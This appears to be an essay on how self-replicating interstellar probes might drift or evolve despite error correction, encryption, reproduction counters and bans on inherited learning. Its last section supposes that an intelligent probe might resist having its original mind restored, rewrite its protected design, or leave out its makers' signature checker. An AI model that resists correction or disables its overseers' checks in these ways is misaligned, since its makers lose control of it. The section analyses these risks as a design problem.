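A checksum would also make broadcasting much easier. Home could transmit just the 256 bits, about four billion times less data than the full design, and each probe could use them to test the master it had received from its parent.

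#### Why germ cells cannot do the same

Cells also check their copies, but only against the DNA they are copying from. As a cell duplicates its DNA, enzymes compare each new letter with its partner on the old strand and replace most of those that don't fit. Other enzymes look for mismatches soon afterwards. If a mismatch survives until the next duplication, the wrong letter gets a matching partner in one of the daughter cells. The pair then looks normal, and the cell has no stored original to check it against.

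Some cells can use a second copy of the same DNA for repairs. Ellery and Eiben mention *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that survives intense radiation with the help of four to ten copies of its genome. Human cells have two sets of chromosomes, but these come from different parents and normally differ at many positions, so a difference between them is not a reliable sign of an error.

A dividing cell also can't keep its original DNA and start again if a copy is faulty. Ellery points out that each daughter cell takes one of the two old strands, whereas a machine can leave its own memory intact while it writes the copy to another. Ellery adds that repairing DNA uses energy to rebuild molecules, while a computer only has to flip a bit.

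Even with these advantages, the error rate would not be exactly zero. Ellery and Eiben conclude that codes might only slow evolution, and say some divergence in a growing population seems inevitable. Ellery's later papers are more confident that codes can prevent it. The two positions differ little in practice if the expected number of errors is as low as 10⁻⁶⁹, but they differ a lot if the codes allow even a few errors per thousand copies.

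### Making copying errors fatal

Designers could also try to prevent a machine with an altered design from reproducing. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, recommended this in guidelines that grew out of a 1999 workshop. Under these guidelines, a device that carries its own complete design would store it encrypted, so that a single copying mistake would scramble the whole design.

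The device would decrypt the blueprint to build its offspring but pass on the encrypted version. With a suitable cipher, every bit of the decrypted blueprint depends on every bit of the encrypted one. If the copier changes a single encrypted bit, about half of the decrypted bits are wrong and the blueprint is useless. Many common ciphers scramble only a short stretch around the error, so the designers would have to choose one that scrambles the whole blueprint.

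Encryption makes errors harmless to later generations, but it doesn't make them rarer. At 0.001 errors per copy, one daughter in 1,000 would receive a useless blueprint, while at 1,000 errors per copy, practically all would. A probe would therefore need to apply error correction to the encrypted blueprint first and rely on encryption only for errors the correction missed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used the Foresight proposal to argue that self-replicating devices need not evolve. The argument relies on Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

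change in the average of a characteristic = covariance of relative fitness and the characteristic.

Relative fitness is how many offspring an individual leaves compared with the average. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, so it is small if either one hardly varies. If encryption makes nearly all the devices identical, selection has almost no variation to act on.

Yudkowsky accepts that a fault in the machinery might pass from one device to the next without changing the blueprint, but doubts that it would help the device reproduce. A fault that let a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000 would give it an advantage of only one part in 100 million. The devices would also run out of material after a small number of generations, before selection could produce anything complicated.

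A reader replied that selection may not need to build anything complicated. If devices have a circuit that tells them when to stop replicating, one mutation that disables it could start unlimited growth. A probe might have a similar weakness in the instruction that sets its number of offspring. In Ellery's model, a probe with two offspring per round triples its line each time. A mutation that raised the number to four would multiply the line by five. After 23 rounds the mutant line would be

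(5 ÷ 3)²³ ≈ 127,000

times as large as a normal line that started at the same time, if there were enough stars for all of them.

This is a good objection to relying on a small number of generations, which Ellery also does. It is weaker against encryption, because a mutation in the encrypted blueprint would ruin the instruction about offspring along with everything else. Ellery suggests giving the most critical instructions, including the number of offspring, extra layers of error correction.

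### Designs meant not to evolve

Nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle recommend building the whole machine so that it cannot evolve. They point out that von Neumann wanted to know how machines could become more complicated over time, so his design had to survive some mutations. A manufacturer has no such need and could use a simpler machine that makes only a limited range of things.

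They also prefer a blueprint, which specifies the parts of the finished machine, to a recipe, which specifies the steps for making it. A change early in a recipe can alter everything that follows, while a late one may make only a small adjustment. Mutations in a recipe can therefore have effects of many sizes, which gives selection more variation to act on.

Freitas and Merkle also say that machines should not exchange designs with each other, and that their blueprints should have a fixed length so that they cannot gain new instructions. They suggest that a checksum could serve as an activation key, so that construction stops if the result is wrong.

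They also expect artificial machines to be brittle, meaning that small changes usually break them. Living things tend to tolerate small mutations because they descend from a long series of ancestors that each survived one. An engineer, however, can go straight to a design that any small change would break. Drexler, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, likewise thought that a self-replicating machine would not automatically be able to evolve, and he called building one that could "a distinct and challenging goal".

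This approach could conflict with what an interstellar probe has to do. Ellery wants probes that can construct almost anything and adapt to conditions in different planetary systems, but would also make their control programs read-only to prevent uncontrolled learning. A probe with a narrow, fixed design would be safer but might fail in conditions its designers had not anticipated.

#### Evidence from self-copying programs

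Experiments with computer programs are evidence against the idea that replicators usually can't evolve. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, used Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves and compete for computer time. They generated 3 billion random programs and found 170 that could replicate. Six of these had 8 instructions, 58 had 15 and 106 had 30.

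The researchers first evolved all 170 programs for 1,000 generations, selecting for faster copying. Most programs more than doubled their fitness, but about 3 per cent did not, and the researchers classed these as evolutionarily sterile. They then gave the 58 programs of length 15 a harder test, which rewarded them for performing nine logic operations. Each program founded ten populations of 10,000, which evolved for 10,000 generations. All 58 evolved at least one operation in at least one population, and most evolved several.

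Ellery and Eiben cite these experiments as evidence that self-replication does not guarantee the ability to evolve. The sterile programs support that, but they were rare, so a designer who assumed that a replicator could not evolve would probably be wrong.

The results are less of a challenge to accurate copying, because the researchers deliberately set a high mutation rate. About one division in ten changed an instruction. At that rate, each population of 10,000 would have had around 10 million mutations over the experiment. The probes in the earlier calculation would have ten times as many without a checksum, though over far fewer generations if the design needed to last for only 23. With a checksum, they would be expected to have none.

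A hand-written program gives some support to the claim about brittleness. It was also 15 instructions long, and it evolved new operations in only one of its ten populations, fewer than any of the 58 random programs did. But it evolved two operations in that population, and its author was not trying to prevent evolution.

Brittleness may also be hard to maintain once some mutants survive. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) started with about 524,000 random programs, none designed to copy itself. The first common replicators used nearly all of their 32 bytes for copying, so a mutation almost anywhere could stop them. Replicators that needed only a few bytes later took over. These tolerated mutations better, and they spread even without rewards for solving mathematical problems.

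Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, suggests auditing a design to see whether any likely mutation would produce another working machine. An audit of a 10¹²-bit design would have to consider 10¹² single-bit changes and about 5 × 10²³ pairs. LaBar and colleagues note that they generally could not tell whether a program would replicate without running it, even though their programs were very short. With a checksum, a probe can reject an altered copy without anyone having to predict what the alteration would do.

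## Heritable changes that a protected master would not stop

A probe could copy its master perfectly and still produce a faulty daughter. The master contains only a design, and the daughter also depends on the machines that its parent built to read, check and carry out that design. Faults in those machines can pass from parent to daughter, as can things that a probe learns or receives from other probes. An intelligent probe might also decide to rewrite the master.

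### Build errors that compound

In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel proposed that ageing and death result from compounding errors in how cells build proteins. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. A ribosome that makes mistakes can therefore produce ribosomes that make more mistakes, even if the cell's DNA stays intact. This process became known as error catastrophe.

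A simplified equation shows when the errors run away. Let *e*ₙ be the share of mistakes in the proteins that the *n*th generation of ribosomes makes. Then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *a* + (*b* × *e*ₙ),

where *a* is the share of mistakes that perfectly built ribosomes would make, and *b* measures how strongly the faults in one generation add to the mistakes of the next. If *b* is less than 1, the error rate settles at *a*/(1 − *b*). With *a* at 1 in 10,000 and *b* at 0.5, for example, the rate rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and levels off at 2 mistakes per 10,000. With *b* at 1.2, it reaches about 187 per 10,000 after 20 generations and keeps rising.

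Kowald (2016) explains in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that more detailed models from the 1970s had the same two outcomes, and that living cells normally operate where the errors settle. The history of life supports this. Every new cell starts with ribosomes from its parent, so ribosomes have been making ribosomes for billions of years. But selection has helped by removing cells whose ribosomes worked badly.

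The evidence for Orgel's idea as a theory of ageing is mixed. The idea predicts that old cells make more faulty proteins than young ones, but *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* notes that many experiments in a variety of organisms failed to find this. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* describes experiments from the 1980s in which human connective-tissue cells made no more mistakes after a long time in culture, and ribosomes from the livers of old mice misread the genetic code no more often than those of young mice. However, a recent review, *Proteostasis and ageing dissidence*, concludes that protein production becomes less accurate with age.

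Even if the recent review is right that old cells have a higher error rate, their errors may level off instead of growing without limit. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* studied mice whose ribosomes make more mistakes than usual. These mice age early, but they survive long enough to do so, which suggests that their errors settle at a higher level.

#### Kowald's model of a failing probe

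Kowald, who works on ageing at Newcastle University, thinks probes would face the same problem. A probe's machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy, and they have to make the next generation's machines for the same work. Freitas and Merkle quote a similar suggestion from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, that a badly built robot arm might tend to build arms with the same error.

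Kowald's model measures how well a probe works as a fraction, *S*, of the original's performance. After *n* generations,

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ.

He sets *q* at 0.95, so each generation loses 5 per cent of its parent's performance. Probes that work less well also take longer to reproduce. The building time in years is

*T*(*n*) = 425 ÷ (*S*(*n*) − 0.1),

which gives 500 years for the first generation. The time grows without limit as *S* approaches 10 per cent, the level at which a probe can no longer build another. *S* drops below that level in the 45th generation. If the stars are five light years apart, the probes never get as far as 225 light years from home. Kowald offers this as a reason why nobody has found such a probe in the solar system.

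The model assumes that errors compound, so it can't be used to test whether they would. With any *q* below 1, the probes eventually fail. If performance instead settled at 90 per cent, each new probe would take about 531 years to build, and the line could continue indefinitely. Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe like this, but argues that they would choose not to.

Greater accuracy slows reproduction, because the machines reject more parts and need more inspection equipment. Kowald reasons that the builders would want results within their own lifetimes, which he guesses might last a few thousand years at most. They would therefore choose a less accurate probe that reproduces quickly, even if its distant descendants might fail.

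This can be tested with his own figures. Probes in the model travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, so each step between stars takes 500 years on top of the building time. The table compares the failing line with a line without build errors that also takes 500 years to build each probe. The last column shows how slowly an error-free line could build its probes and still arrive at the same time as the failing one.

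| Distance from home | Failing line arrives after | Error-free line arrives after | Break-even building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 light years | 3,100 years | 3,000 years | 530 years |
| 100 light years | 29,000 years | 20,000 years | 950 years |
| 200 light years | 143,000 years | 40,000 years | 3,100 years |

Builders who cared only about the first 3,000 years would gain from greater accuracy only if it added less than about 6 per cent to the building time. Kowald could well be right about them. But builders who wanted to reach stars 100 light years away should accept greater accuracy even if it nearly doubled the building time.

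For the argument to explain the absence of probes, every civilisation must also make the same choice, which is the objection Ellery raised against Sagan. All of a civilisation's probes must also decay at similar rates. A line that lost 1 per cent per generation instead of 5 would continue for about 230 generations and get more than 1,100 light years from home. If a few lines were better built and passed on that advantage, they would keep spreading after the others had stopped.

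#### Measuring parts against a fixed standard

To stop build errors from compounding, a probe could compare each new part with the dimensions in the master instead of with its own parts. This requires reliable measurement, and measuring instruments can drift like any other tool. The blog article *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) suggests using physical constants. On Earth, the definition of the metre depends on the speed of light, and the definition of the second depends on the frequency of radiation from caesium atoms. These are the same at every star, so a probe could calibrate its instruments without relying on its parent's. Calibrating this way would reduce *b* in the equation for ribosomes, because a fault in one generation would have less effect on the next.

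A probe would still have to build the instruments. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, points out that a 1980 study of a self-replicating factory assumed the factory could make about 90 to 96 per cent of its own components. The rest include sensors and precision bearings, which are among the hardest parts to make and which a probe would need for accurate measurement. If home supplied them, their quality would not decline from one generation to the next, but the probes could reproduce only while supplies lasted.

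Marinko mentions a similar difficulty with furnaces, which need heat-resistant linings made in other furnaces. A slightly impure lining could contaminate the metal in every tool the furnace produced, including the tools for building the next furnace. The master would still specify a pure lining, but a probe could not correct the impurity without a way to detect it.

### Surface patterns inherited without DNA changes

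In *Paramecium*, a build error can pass down a lineage. The cell's silent nucleus resembles a protected master, but part of the body plan passes to descendants outside both of the cell's nuclei. Rows of tiny beating hairs called cilia cover the cell's surface, and each cilium grows from a structure called a basal body.

Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn produced cells in which some rows of cilia faced the wrong way. The cells' descendants inherited the reversed rows, although their genes had not changed. *Origins of cellular geometry* explains that a new basal body always forms at a particular angle to an existing one, so a reversed row grows by adding more reversed basal bodies. *Motile Cilia* notes that the supporting structures around the basal bodies were also reversed.

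Doublets, which are *Paramecium* cells with two complete sets of surface structures, give further evidence that genes are not responsible. They can arise when two mating cells fail to separate, and their descendants are doublets as well. *Polarity in Ciliate Models* describes what happens when a doublet mates with a normal cell:

1. Each cell keeps one of its own reproductive nuclei and gives another to its partner.
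2. The two nuclei in each cell fuse, which leaves both cells with the same genes in their nuclei.
3. The cells separate and divide. The doublet's descendants are doublets, and the normal cell's descendants are normal.

Sonneborn's group also argued that DNA in the basal bodies could not explain the patterns. According to *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith II*, only the arrangement of the components differed.

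A probe would be less vulnerable to this kind of inheritance than *Paramecium*. When *Paramecium* divides, each daughter keeps part of the old surface and extends it. A probe would assemble its daughter separately, without including a piece of its own frame. But if the parent used its frame as a guide for aligning new parts, a bend in that frame could pass to every later generation, much as a reversed row of cilia does in *Paramecium*.

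#### Whether selection would favour build errors

Yudkowsky calls transmissible build errors "prions", after misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. His example of a device that copies itself very slightly faster suggests that he expects such errors to have little effect on reproduction. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* adds that selection can build complicated adaptations only if offspring reliably inherit a characteristic over many generations. DNA is copied this reliably because its letters are distinct units. If descendants stop resembling an ancestor after about four generations, selection on that ancestor's characteristics has no lasting effect.

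There is good reason to doubt that build errors could produce complicated new machinery, because a dimension that is slightly wrong in one generation will probably be wrong by a different amount in the next. The reversed rows of cilia in *Paramecium* last much longer because each new basal body copies an existing orientation, but such cases seem to be uncommon.

Yudkowsky's argument does not rule out simpler changes, and Kowald's reasoning suggests one that selection could favour. If strict inspection slows reproduction, a gauge that wrongly accepts poor parts will speed it up. Suppose this fault cuts the building time from 500 years to 450, while travel still takes 500 years. Each generation then takes 950 years instead of 1,000, so after 19,000 years the faulty line has completed 20 generations and the normal line 19. If each line triples in every generation, the faulty line is then three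 times as large.

Poor parts might eventually stop the faulty line from reproducing, but by then it could outnumber the other lines. Build errors can also accumulate without selection. In Kowald's model every probe gets worse at the same rate, so selection has no differences between probes to act on.

### Failed checks and copying limits

A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* argues that selection can have dramatic results in a single step, without creating any new structures. The comment's first example is a single mutation that could disable a device's stop circuit. Its second is based on the economist Robin Hanson's idea of space colonists who burn up shared resources to spread faster. If even a few such colonists exist at the start, their descendants will eventually dominate the frontier, even without any mutation.

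For probes, the likeliest single-step failures are in the machinery that checks copies or limits their number. Suppose that one new master in 1,000 contains an error, as in the earlier calculation, and that the checking machinery has failed in one parent in a million. If the two kinds of fault are independent, then among 10¹¹ copies

10¹¹ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 100

faulty masters will go undetected. With machinery that always worked, the expected number was 10⁻⁶⁹.

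Most of these errors would not help a probe reproduce. The worst case is an error in the part of the master that describes the checker. The daughter would then build a checker that didn't work, and its descendants would inherit both the bad design and every later copying error. This would require both a copying error and a failure of the parent's checker, because a working checker would reject the altered master.

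A second checker in each probe would reduce the expected number of undetected faulty masters from 100 to 0.0001, if the two checkers failed independently. They might not, since the same parent would build both, perhaps with the same worn tools. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a study of programmable chips that used three copies of each circuit and took a majority vote. Up to 13 per cent of radiation-induced faults could escape this protection, because the radiation altered the memory that set the chip's wiring.

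How a checker fails also matters. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked why a device needed encryption when an integrity check, such as a checksum, would be easier. The reply was that a device with a broken check might otherwise work normally, whereas a device with a broken decryption routine could not read its instructions. Designers could apply the same principle to a probe, for example by having its checker produce a key that the construction machinery needed, so that most checker failures would prevent reproduction.

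#### A counter based on telomeres

Ellery proposes limiting reproduction with a counter modelled on telomeres, the chromosome ends that shorten as cells divide. Most human body cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions because their telomeres have become too short. The probe's equivalent would be a row of blank memory cells attached to the memory that holds its design. Before each round of reproduction, the parent would physically remove one memory cell, and its daughters would inherit the shortened row. A probe with no blank cells left could not reproduce. A physical row should be more robust than a number in software, which a single flipped bit could change.

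A limit of 23 rounds would also cap copy depth at 23, but it would stop the probes long before they crossed the Galaxy in ten-light-year steps.

The row alone is enough if a parent builds one daughter per round. To build two, it needs a second counter that stops it after the second daughter. If that counter stuck, the parent could keep building daughters without using up more of the row. Ellery compares this to cancer. The cells in 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and so escape the normal limit on division.

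As a last defence, Ellery suggests storing a computer virus that would disable the probe's neural networks if the probe started building a third daughter. This would add protection if the virus had its own way of detecting the third daughter, but it might never activate if it relied on the counter that had failed.

Telomeres do not limit the number of generations in animals, because germ cells keep telomerase active. A limited row would make a line of probes mortal, unlike an animal's germline. It would also create selection for longer rows, since any probe that lengthened its row would have descendants after the others had stopped reproducing.

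### Decay hidden by error correction

Good error correction can hide the fact that the underlying machinery is getting worse. The table applies the earlier majority-voting formula, 3*p*², to a 10¹²-bit master that a probe stores in three copies.

| Chance of an error in each stored bit | Chance after the vote | Average errors per copy of the master |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000003 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0003 |
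| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.03 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 |

If the memory became 100 times less reliable, 97 per cent of the copies would still be perfect. After another tenfold decline, nearly every copy would contain errors.

Such a decline could be gradual. Suppose build errors make each generation's memory 10 per cent less reliable than its parent's, starting from the top row of the table. After 36 generations, only about one copy in 350 would have an error. By the 73rd generation, the average copy would have about three errors, and every later copy would inherit them.

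Selection would do little to prevent this decline. At first, a probe with slightly worse memory would produce daughters as quickly as any other, and nearly all of them would receive a perfect master. The drift-barrier hypothesis predicts something similar in living things. If an organism evolved error correction that hid most of its copying machinery's mistakes, selection could no longer maintain that machinery's accuracy. The machinery could then deteriorate until its mistakes mattered again, leaving the organism with no fewer errors than before.

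In cells, faults in the machinery may also alter the stored design. Ribosomes make the proteins that copy and repair DNA, and *Phenotypic and Genetic Consequences of Protein Damage* puts the error rate in making proteins at about 100,000 times the mutation rate. An error in a protein that copies DNA could cause mutations, which the cell would pass on even after replacing the faulty protein. In a probe, a badly built copying head could similarly turn a temporary fault into a permanent change in the master.

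Engineers can look for hidden decay in ways that cells can't. A probe could record how many errors its memory corrected and replace the memory once the number passed a limit. In the example above, corrections would rise by 10 per cent per generation from the start, so the probe could detect the problem dozens of generations before it affected many masters. The probe could also put deliberate errors into a test file and confirm that the checker found them all.

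The warning would help only if the probe could make better memory than it already had. If worn tools had made the memory bad, they could make a replacement that was just as bad. A long voyage makes this harder because, as Marinko points out, repair systems age too. We have almost no experience of machines that have worked for more than about 50 years, and some of the voyages Marinko considers would last tens of thousands of years.

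### Learned settings and messages

A probe's working copy could change as the probe learned, much as an animal's brain does. If the probe built its daughters only from the master, what it had learned would be lost when it stopped working. Learning would become heritable if the parent also copied its learned settings into a daughter, perhaps so that the daughter could start work sooner. Most inherited changes in a worm's small RNAs fade within a few generations, but a digital copy of learned settings could last as long as the master.

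Ellery and Eiben would prevent this by stopping their lunar machines from learning at all. Neural networks would control the machines, and a network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its artificial neurons affect each other. Engineers would train the networks in advance, and the machines would print them as circuits with fixed weights. Ellery and Eiben have shown that a circuit of two such neurons can steer a small robot around obstacles.

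Fixed weights create a problem because the circuits are analogue, meaning they work with continuously varying voltages, and small differences in manufacture affect how they behave. Each new circuit therefore needs some fine-tuning, which means changing the weights. A probe with fixed weights also couldn't adjust to a worn joint or an unfamiliar kind of rock.

One solution would be to let probes learn but not pass on what they learn. Each daughter would start with the weights in the master and tune its own circuits against physical standards. A parent should not tune them by comparing the daughter's performance with its own, because the parent's quirks could then pass to the daughter. According to Freitas and Merkle, a replicator becomes less safe as it gathers information from more varied sources and as it can pass more varied information to its offspring. This solution could work partly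 because only the second risk leads directly to heritable drift.

Ellery and Eiben consider a different compromise: permitting learning but guiding it by building some structure into the network beforehand. They doubt that designers could fully control the result, and they warn that partial control may be worse than none because it gives an illusion of safety. This is a strong objection to letting a single powerful machine learn freely, but it applies less to a ban on inherited learning, since an inspector could compare a new daughter's settings with the master.

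Messages between probes could spread changes faster than reproduction does. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that the software of communicating nanodevices is more likely to evolve than their hardware, because software can copy itself many times, quickly and accurately. A message that caused each probe to forward it would act like a virus. It could pass between lineages at the speed of light and change how probes behaved without altering any master.

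Ellery and Eiben would let their machines receive messages but not send them to each other, so a message could never spread from one machine to the next. An interstellar probe, however, would need a transmitter to send its discoveries home. Its designers could instead make probes ignore everything except instructions from home, but then one probe could not warn another about a danger.

Another commenter thinks designers will eventually abandon such restrictions, because devices that cannot change will be at a disadvantage when their environment changes or something like a disease attacks them. In reply, someone suggests that if all replicators are fragile from the beginning, there may never be an arms race that requires them to adapt. That could hold for probes from one civilisation, but starting out fragile would not protect them from a competitor whose probes could adapt.

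### Deliberate revision

Kowald assumes that probes will never decide to change their mission. This is reasonable for a machine that follows a fixed program, but a probe intelligent enough to run a mine and a factory without help might also be able to redesign itself. It could conclude that a different master would serve its purpose better, or its purpose could change.

The methods that protect a master from accidents do not stop deliberate changes. A probe that rewrote its master could calculate a new checksum to match. Its makers could require every new master to carry a digital signature that only they could produce. But the probe builds every part of its daughters, so it could leave out the part that checks the signature. The master is therefore safe only if the probe's goals do not lead it to change the master.

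*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly. Institutions run by AGI could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Part of the argument is that error correction and widely distributed copies can protect digital information from almost any accident, which leaves worldwide catastrophes and intelligent action as the main threats.

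A probe could similarly keep a copy of its original mind beside the master and restore that copy at regular intervals, or before each round of reproduction. This would erase any gradual change in its goals since the last restoration. The intervals would have to be short enough that the probe did not come to oppose being restored.

Restoring the original mind works best if the probe's values are separate from its knowledge. If both depend on the same network weights, restoring the old values also erases what the probe has learned. The probe could keep written records for the restored mind to read, but those records might lead it to the same conclusions that changed its predecessor's goals. A mind that has learned about new situations may also interpret and apply the same stored values differently.

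The makers might also want to revise the master, sometimes with good reason. The mouse breeders' frozen embryos preserved a faulty *Nnt* gene that nobody had noticed, and a probe's original design could easily contain a similar mistake.

A revision sent from home could take up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. Probes at different distances would be using different versions for much of that time, and some might never receive the new one. Each generation of senders might also approve a small change to the version it inherited, until the probes were doing something the original builders would have rejected. Comparing each proposed revision with the original master, as well as with the current version, would show how far the design had moved.
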